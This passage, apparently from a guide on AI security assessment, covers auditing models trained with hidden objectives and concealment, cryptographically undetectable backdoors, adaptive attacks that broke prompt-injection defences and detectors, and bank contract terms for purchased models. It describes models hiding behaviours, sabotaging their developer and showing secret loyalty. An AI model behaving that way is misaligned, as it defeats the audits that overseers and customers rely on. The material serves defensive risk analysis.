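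The three best tools are all black-box, but a tester can't use them through an ordinary chat window. They require an interface that lets the tester remove the chat format, have the model write the user's turn, or begin the model's reply. Someone negotiating access with a supplier should ask for these functions by name, because "black-box access" may not include them.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they reduced success by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

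More access can make an audit worse because it gives the agent more evidence to misinterpret. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time following them up. In other audits, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles.

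The results depend a great deal on which behaviour the tester is looking for. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 using the sparse autoencoder. It found it in 14 using another white-box tool, which describes activations in words, and in 15 using either of two black-box tools with a helper. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped with those. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

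These results are evidence against the idea that white-box access is always better, but they are weaker evidence that black-box access is enough. The best tool still missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of audits, even though the agent had been told there was something to find. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

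A clean audit with such tools should therefore change a buyer's mind only a little. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5 per cent, which is (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9). If it finds 22.2 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

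Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three white-box tools all helped find a planted racial bias, but steering made a planted age bias harder to find. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a research site, reports that agents with a tool that turns activations into readable explanations did better than baselines on an auditing benchmark. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript at predicting how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt changed. Predicting such changes is a different task from finding an objective, so this result doesn't contradict the auditing result.

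Narrow behaviours are especially hard for black-box testers to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the audits missed a model's secret loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and knowing this raised the detection rate only modestly.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), published two years before AuditBench, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that auditors should have white-box access, including permission to train the model further. They also argued for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

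They mainly argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. A finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but can't show that none exists, whereas studying the model's internals might provide evidence that there is none. They give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. A tester could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users for weeks and still miss a case. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, the tester would have better grounds for ruling the problem out.

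They also point out that black-box testers can't tell a system's parts apart, as in the EchoLeak case. If the system refuses a request, testers don't know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

A third argument is that attackers with white-box access can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. Casper and colleagues say such attacks dominate for image systems. For language models, they concede that some black-box methods are competitive and that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers. They still want both white-box and black-box attacks, because white-box methods find nonsensical-looking strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

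Developers worry that auditors could leak a model. The paper suggests letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, but it describes designing an interface that is both flexible and secure as an unsolved problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which provides evidence about how the system really behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

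AuditBench is a more serious challenge, because it shows that current white-box tools often don't deliver the promised advantage. But it tested only some of the access that Casper and colleagues ask for. Its agents never saw the training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's audit had. The results also come mainly from one base model and a small auditing agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. For now, training records from a supplier may be more useful to a tester than access to activations.

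### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Some flaws could stay hidden even from a skilled tester with every tool. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering an application. The company could then sell applicants advice on which of the last digits in the loan amount to change.

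The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. The classifier works normally unless the signature is valid, which activates the backdoor.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure, and no efficient algorithm that only queries the classifier can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

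To see why testing fails, suppose that one input in 2¹²⁸ carries a valid signature. A tester who sends a trillion random inputs has about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of triggering the backdoor. Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't help, because finding one that works would amount to forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several altered applications can't produce a new one.

White-box access could help here, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. But they also prove that, in a simple kind of network with one layer of random features, no efficient test can detect a second type of backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. To plant it, the trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points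 in many dimensions) are hard to solve. This second backdoor is easier for others to exploit, however, because anyone who sees one altered input can work out how to alter others.

Together, the theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. They don't show that any supplier has planted one. The white-box theorem doesn't cover today's large language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks that the trainer scrambles after training, and applies related techniques to language models.

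The theorems also don't rule out finding ordinary flaws. A backdoored model is undetectable only in the sense that it looks like an honestly trained one. If the honest model leaks data or follows instructions in retrieved documents, the backdoored model does too, and testers can find the flaw in either. Attackers can exploit such flaws without a secret key. The objective in Anthropic's experiment was also easier to find than a cryptographic backdoor because it affected ordinary answers.

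The result depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and already has examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. It covers recovering the rule but not detecting that one exists. Even with these limits, the proof is a reason to draw "an outsider poisons the training data" and "the supplier tampers with the training" as separate leaves.

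Some defences work without detecting the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application several times and average the results, which stops small changes from having a large effect. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The bank could also train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that such training doesn't alter. If the bank only needs somebody else's computers, it could supply the random numbers for training itself and demand proof that the supplier ran the training correctly. This works less well when the bank is paying for the supplier's expertise.

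### What 300 clean trials show

For ordinary flaws, a clean test is worth something, and we can calculate how much. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no success, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent, in line with the earlier calculation for Singapore's pilot, though the true rate could be zero.

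An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 99.996 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. So the 300 clean trials can't rule out near-certain success for a persistent attacker. To keep the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts below 5 per cent, the chance of success per attempt would have to be below about 0.005 per cent, and the tester would need about 58,000 clean trials to support that.

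The approximation fails for very small tests, where the exact formula is better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. Two harmless models give a 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate of 1 − √0.05, or 78 per cent. Three successes out of three give a bound of 63 per cent on the miss rate, and only for saboteurs like these, which hadn't learned to conceal anything.

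The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every success and that the trials are independent. If an automated judge detects only 80 per cent of successes, 300 trials with no detected successes give a bound of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25 per cent. If a tester rewords 30 prompts ten times each, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would give a bound closer to 10 per cent.

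### An attacker who learns from each failure

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. An attacker can use other prompts and learn from each failure to improve the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing a fixed list of known attacks.

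The researchers used four kinds of attack. One uses the model's weights to calculate changes to the prompt. Another trains a language model to write attacks and rewards it for progress. A third keeps the most promising prompts and has a language model vary them. These three all run in a loop that produces candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. The fourth came from more than 500 people in an online competition.

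| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text, or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model against injections (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

The researchers also attacked four detectors that screen for malicious text. They got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs. An attack designed without knowledge of this defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

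Running more fixed prompts would not have predicted these results. A tester could run 30,000 of them without a successful attack and get an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the success rate, p. That bound could be correct even if an adaptive attacker succeeded in nearly every case, because p is an average over the tester's prompts and the attacker looks for exceptions.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, and the attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might never see. They also chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so the figures show that the defences can fail but not how they rank against each other. The people in the competition, however, had only limited information and still succeeded in every case. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded 100 per cent of the time,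 compared with 69 per cent for the automated search. Hundreds of people together are a stronger attacker than most companies will face, although a popular assistant has far more users than that.

Nasr and colleagues found that attacks calculated from a model's weights are unreliable against language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. A tester who can't see inside the model can therefore carry out some of the strongest known attacks, provided the scope allows enough attempts and the supplier doesn't block the tester's account partway through.

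### Entering the results on a leaf

None of the clean results above justifies marking a leaf as impossible. The leaf stays untested, in the sense used for the shop's tree. A note should record what the testers tried and what access they had, because a clean audit through a chat window is weaker evidence than one with better tools.

| Result | Value | Note beside the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Audit finds a hidden objective | possible | the behaviour and how the testers confirmed it |
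| Audit finds nothing | untested | access, tools, number of audits, how often such audits miss a planted behaviour |
| No success with 300 fixed prompts | untested | "below 1 per cent for prompts like these", and where the prompts came from |
| Adaptive attack fails | untested | number of attempts, computing power, what feedback the attacker received |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | possible | the same details, so that others can judge which attackers could repeat it |
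| Supplier could have planted a backdoor | untested | evidence about the supplier and the training, since no prompt test can close this leaf |

If the analyst can't close the backdoor leaf, they can look at the other conditions under the same AND node. The attacker also has to get an altered input to the model, and the model's answer has to cause harm. In the loan example, the bank could round the requested amount before passing it to the classifier, so that the last digits can't carry the trigger, though the supplier could have used another field. The bank could also have a person check large loans, whatever the classifier recommends.

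If an analyst enters zero in a probability tree after a clean test, every AND node above it also becomes zero. The analyst can instead calculate the tree twice, once with zero and once with the upper bound. The bound has to cover the whole attack, including repeated attempts. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, the range after 300 clean trials is 0 to 99.996 per cent, so the tester has learned almost nothing about whether that attacker would eventually succeed. If the system locked the attacker out after ten tries, the same trials would give an upper bound of about 10 per cent, as long as the attacker used prompts like the tester's and couldn't open another account.

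## A bank buying a model it cannot inspect: tests and contract terms

The attack tree for the loan classifier with a hidden backdoor had a leaf that no prompt test could rule out. The tree for a bank that buys access to a language model has several such leaves. In an invented example, a bank with customers in the United States and the European Union wants an assistant that answers customers' questions by searching the bank's policy documents and their account records. A supplier runs the language model on its own servers, so the bank can send prompts and read answers but can't inspect the weights, the training data or the supplier's network. For attacks on those parts, the bank needs contract terms as well as tests.

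### The 2011 advice on purchased models

Banks were buying models they couldn't inspect, such as credit scores, long before language models. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, banks should validate purchased models just as they validate their own, which means checking that a model performs as expected for its intended use.

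RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates such models, lists the usual obstacles. The bank often can't interview the developer or review the code, and the documentation and development data may be inadequate or missing. The attachment to the guidance, also published by the OCC (2011), has a passage on what to do about this:

- Get evidence from the supplier about the model's design, intended use, test results and limitations.
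- Test the bank's own use of the model. If the supplier withholds code, rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes) and benchmarking (comparing the model with others).
- Keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, and plan for the day the supplier withdraws the model or goes out of business.

To run a sensitivity analysis on the assistant, the bank could change one figure in an account record and check that only the relevant part of the answer changes. To benchmark the assistant, the bank could ask another supplier's model the same 500 questions and have staff read the answers that differ. Agreement between the two models would be weaker evidence than it looks, because both suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages.

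Under the 2011 letter, a bank whose validation falls short should tell senior management about the model's limitations and consider compensating controls, such as restricting what it uses the model for. Restricting the model's use resembles the advice from the OpenClaw trees, where limiting the agent's actions achieved more than trying to make the model resist every injection.

### What applies in the United States in late 2026

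The vendor passage is no longer in force because the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new vendor section, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still accepts that a bank might not receive the code, data or methodology, and still recommends understanding the model's design and development data and monitoring its results. It no longer lists what a supplier should provide or advises banks to plan for losing the supplier.

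A footnote that matters more for the assistant excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank is supposed to determine the controls for them through its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that failing to follow the guidance won't lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models it covers.

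The OCC partly filled this gap in November. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The framework also covers ordinary chatbots, because "super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. One of the framework's 16 components is third-party and vendor risk (OCC, 2026).

| Document | Covers the assistant? | Status in late 2026 |
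|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | not by name | replaced in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | no | in force, but not enforceable |
| Guidance on third-party relationships (2023) | yes, as a purchased service | in force; agencies have proposed a replacement |
| OCC examiner framework (2026) | yes | in use, but sets no new requirements |

The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) picks out four vendor issues from the framework: whether the bank can see what supplier-run agents do, whether the supplier reports incidents, how it handles changes to the AI's functions, and who is responsible for errors or harm to customers. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if a supplier's update can change how the system behaves.

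Examiners can ask difficult questions even without an enforceable rule. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks how they limit AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. If the supplier runs the agent, the bank may be unable to answer unless its contract gives it access to the logs.

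### What European law puts in the contract

In the EU, some of these terms are compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 30 sets out what their contracts for digital services must contain. If a supplier hosts a model and the bank uses it continuously, that would ordinarily count as such a service. If the bank instead downloaded an open model and ran it on its own machines, the developer might not be providing a continuing service for a contract to cover.

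Every contract must describe the service and specify where the supplier processes data. It must cover the protection and return of that data, and the bank's rights to end the contract. The supplier must help with incidents that involve its service, at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand.

Article 30 requires more if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. An assistant that handles payments might well qualify, but one that gives out branch opening hours probably wouldn't. The supplier must then report developments that could materially affect the service, test its contingency plans and take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems. The bank also gets rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period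 when it leaves.

The audit right is strong as written, but it concerns the supplier's performance of the service, and the article doesn't mention weights or training data. The two sides can also agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A model supplier with thousands of customers on the same servers has an obvious reason to propose this. If the bank wants evidence about how the supplier filtered its training data, it should ask for it explicitly.

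Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, a supplier of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on it, even if their contract doesn't require it. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and include information about the type and origin of the training data and how the supplier selected it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Suppliers can still protect trade secrets, so the bank may get a general description of the data rather than a list of sources.

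Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems only, requiring a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the builder needs to comply with the Act. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A customer-service assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk, but the bank would need to reconsider that if the assistant helped decide who gets a loan.

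### Dividing the system between supplier and bank

Before negotiating, the bank has to know which parts of the system each side controls. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE report, adapts the US government's existing security controls to AI. It divides an AI system into four elements and requires at least one of them to address each risk. The last column below applies this division to the bank.

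| Element | What it includes | Who controls it here |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | network, computers and storage | both, each for its own servers |
| AI platform | application, AI software and operating system | mainly the bank for the assistant, the supplier for the model service |
| AI model | the program that turns inputs into outputs | supplier |
| AI data | data for training and tuning | supplier |

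The bank's own documents, which the assistant searches, are easy to miss because SAFE-AI defines AI data as only the data used for training and tuning. The bank should add these documents to its part of the platform. Otherwise, the bank and the vendor could each assume that the other is guarding against poisoned documents.

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides responsibility in more detail. It lists security controls and indicates which parties are responsible for them, with separate roles for companies that supply models and companies that build applications. For a shared control, the contract still has to specify who does what. If both sides are responsible for logging, for example, the supplier might record which model version produced an answer while the bank records which customer received it.

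Kressel and colleagues say that most organisations acquire models with "little or no method of determining the risks". They also say that suppliers of commercial language models train them on huge, poorly defined datasets and haven't described the contents well. So even a cooperative supplier may be unable to prove that its training data is clean.

### Stating assumptions about the parts nobody can see

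The bank will therefore have to assume some things about the supplier. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes a way to write these assumptions down, even if the supplier's systems are completely closed. The method starts with the parts of an AI system that an attacker might want to read or change, and groups these assets into eight types, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters such as weights.

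For each asset, the analyst states what an attacker might be able to do to it. The method has four levels of reading, because just calling the bank's prompts "confidential" would hide important differences. An attacker might read all of the prompts, read some of them, infer something about their contents, or only observe how often the bank sends them, which would reveal little more than how busy the assistant is.

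An attacker's ability to change an asset also has four levels. At the strongest, the attacker can change it in any way. Weaker levels include contributing material to the asset and influencing it indirectly. The ninth and last capability concerns availability.

The analyst then follows each capability through the system, where it usually becomes weaker. For example, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to the training data can influence the model and therefore its answers. An attacker who can rewrite one of the bank's policy documents can change part of the prompt when the assistant retrieves that document, but not the whole prompt.

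For the bank, three assumptions might look like this:

| Asset | Assumption | Grounds for it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | outsiders can contribute text but not change the data at will | supplier's account of its sources and filtering | attacker has more influence over the model and its answers |
| Weights | only authorised supplier staff can change them | independent audit of how the supplier releases models | attacker can replace or alter the model |
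| Prompts | outsiders can observe traffic at most | encryption, contract terms and a security report | attacker can read customers' data |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues want defenders to quantify and justify such assumptions. Quantifying here means choosing a capability from the scale, which doesn't measure how likely the attacker is to have it. A leaf that rests on an assumption stays "untested" in the three-valued tree from the scoping example, even if the assumption is well justified.

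The method is most useful when something changes. Suppose the supplier announces that an intruder altered files in its training pipeline. The bank can find its assumption about training data in the table, trace it to the model and the model's answers, and see which branches of its tree to review. Without the table, it would have to work out what everyone had assumed when they signed the contract.

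Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that methods that start from one attack require too much knowledge of the supplier's systems and make the analyst repeat the work for each new attack. An attack tree has these weaknesses because it starts from a goal, but it also shows which assumptions matter for that goal, so the bank can ask for evidence about those first.

### From leaf to clause to evidence

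A contract clause can give the bank notice that something has happened or will happen, proof that the supplier did what it promised, or a remedy if it didn't. None of these can make an attack impossible, since the attacker isn't a party to the contract. The table applies this to four leaves on the supplier's side.

| Leaf | Clause to ask for | Evidence | What the bank gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | description of sources and filtering; notice of any poisoning found | documentation and the supplier's test results | partial proof; notice only after discovery |
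| Silent model change | fixed version; notice and time to test before a change | version number with each answer, change log, the bank's repeated tests | notice, and proof of many breaches |
| Leaked prompts | no training on the bank's data; short storage; limits on staff and subcontractors | account settings, deletion records, independent audit | partial proof; remedy |
| Breach at the supplier | notice within a fixed time; logs; help; right to leave | incident reports and independent security tests | notice after discovery; remedy |

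The bank's own tests provide the least evidence about the first leaf, poisoning. The bank can check whether the model gives false answers about its products, but the test prompts may never include a planted trigger. The supplier's description of its filtering can show that it screened for known kinds of poisoning, but not that the screening caught everything.

The contract and tests work best together on the silent model change leaf. The 2011 guidance recommended reviewing each model at least once a year, but a supplier could replace a hosted model several times between reviews. If the contract fixes the version and requires, say, 60 days' notice of a change, the bank can test the replacement before customers use it. The bank also needs a way to detect unannounced changes.

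One way for the bank to detect a change in the model is to send it the same 300 test questions every day and count the wrong answers. Suppose the model usually gets 2 per cent wrong, or about six, and the bank investigates if it sees 11 or more. If the errors are independent, this gives a false alarm on about 4 per cent of days, or roughly once every three and a half weeks. If an update raises the error rate to 5 per cent, the bank has about an 89 per cent chance of noticing on the first day.

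The same test has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 per cent in one day. It would also miss a change that affects only rare questions or one particular attack. The bank should therefore repeat its security tests after each announced update.

The most important question about prompt leaks is whether the supplier trains on the bank's prompts. Kressel and colleagues point out that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume that the information is now in the model and could come out again. The contract can ban training on the bank's data, but the bank can't watch the supplier obey the ban. It could put unique invented names in some prompts and ask later versions of the model about them. If a name came back, the bank would have good evidence of a leak, but if none did, the supplier might still have stored or trained on the prompts.

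How long the supplier keeps prompts can matter more than the notice period, which is often prominent in a breach clause. Suppose the supplier stores prompts for 30 days, an intruder goes unnoticed for another 30, and the supplier tells the bank three days after finding out. If the bank stops sending data as soon as it hears, an intruder who can read both stored and new prompts gets 63 days of them. Cutting the notice period to one day reduces this to 61 days. If the supplier instead kept the three-day notice period but stored nothing after answering, the intruder would get 33 days.

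A remedy also leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged. It reduces the bank's loss, often only up to a limit. If a breach costs the bank $10 million and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of $400,000, the supplier pays at most 4 per cent of the loss. Customers whose data leaked may get nothing under that clause. The bank therefore shouldn't treat the supplier's promise of compensation as a reason to lower a leaf's likelihood.

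A bank cannot test a vague contract promise such as "use AI responsibly." The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends contract limits that the bank can test, such as the exact accounts an agent may use and when it must ask a person. In its example, a customer-service agent may answer account questions and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. A tester can check the refund limit by trying to get a refund from the agent.

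Mayer Brown also suggests that the supplier report actions outside the agreed limits even if they are too minor to give the bank a remedy. These reports would help the person maintaining the attack tree, because even a five-dollar refund outside the limits shows that somebody, or the agent itself, got past the control.

### Permission to test

The bank also has to make sure the contract allows the tests it depends on. A supplier's ordinary terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, because the supplier can't easily tell a customer's tester from a real attacker. OpenAI's terms of use from late 2024 barred users from bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic's usage policy from 2025 barred jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to produce harmful outputs, unless the company had authorised them beforehand. A tester can therefore ask Anthropic for authorisation, but under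 either company's terms, a bank should get written permission before it starts testing.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that such terms discourage independent safety research, because researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that AI companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical one protects their accounts from suspension.

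Because criminals could claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on how people behave, and that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who gets access. This wouldn't catch every impostor, but criminals already have little reason to obey the terms, so the present rules mainly deter people who care about following them.

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let AI researchers bypass digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the law on digital locks. The account terms therefore still determine what a tester may do.

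Unlike an independent researcher, a bank is already negotiating a contract with the supplier, so it can include a small safe harbour for testing. The clause should name the test accounts, the kinds of attack and the number of prompts allowed, and bar the supplier from suspending those accounts for permitted tests. The number of prompts matters because adaptive attacks can need many attempts. The contract should also let the bank share the results with its supervisors and outside testers.

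The supplier can reasonably set limits too. Permission to attack the bank's assistant shouldn't extend to the servers that other customers share. For those servers, the bank can ask for a report from the supplier's outside testers. It should check the report's scope first, since a test of the supplier's website gives almost no information about who can change the model's weights. The supplier will probably also want time to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it.

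### When the supplier refuses

A large bank may get most of these clauses, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the agencies' concern that community banks suffer because so few companies dominate the market for core banking software. The most capable closed models also come from a small number of suppliers, so small banks that buy them are likely to face the same problem.

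On 11 September 2026, US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that a bank would match its checks and contract negotiations to the risk of each relationship, and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. The agencies extended the comment period in November, so the proposal isn't final (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

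The proposal also covers consortia, through which banks can work together. If an independent assessment of a model supplier cost $200,000, ten banks could share it for $20,000 each, and the supplier would deal with only one group of assessors. The assessment would cover only what the banks have in common, so each bank would still have to test its own documents, filters and permissions.

Accepting a risk doesn't change the leaf from "untested" to "impossible". The bank should record who accepted the risk and which missing evidence would change the decision. As with the loan classifier, it should also look for a condition under the same AND node that it controls itself. Suppose the attacker's goal is to have the assistant move money out of a customer's account:

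- Make the model request the payment (OR)
  - through poisoned training data
  - through a change to the model at the supplier
  - through instructions in a message or document
- Have the bank's systems carry out the request

The bank can't rule out the first two alternatives. But if it gives the assistant no access to the payment system, and testers confirm that the assistant has no other way to reach it, the second condition can't be met, so the attack is impossible. In a related example from the OCC's framework, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text for staff.

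This closes only one attack tree, because the assistant could still give a customer a fraudster's account number, and the customer could then make the payment. To prevent this, the bank would have to check account numbers in the answers against a list it controls, using ordinary code outside the model.

Leaked prompts are harder to deal with because the supplier has to receive a prompt to answer it. The bank can replace names and account numbers with placeholders before sending the text and put the real ones back afterwards. An intruder at the supplier would then get less, though a description of a divorce or an illness may still identify the customer. If the assistant can't work without such details and the supplier won't say how long it keeps them, the bank can send questions that contain them to a member of staff or to a model on its own servers.
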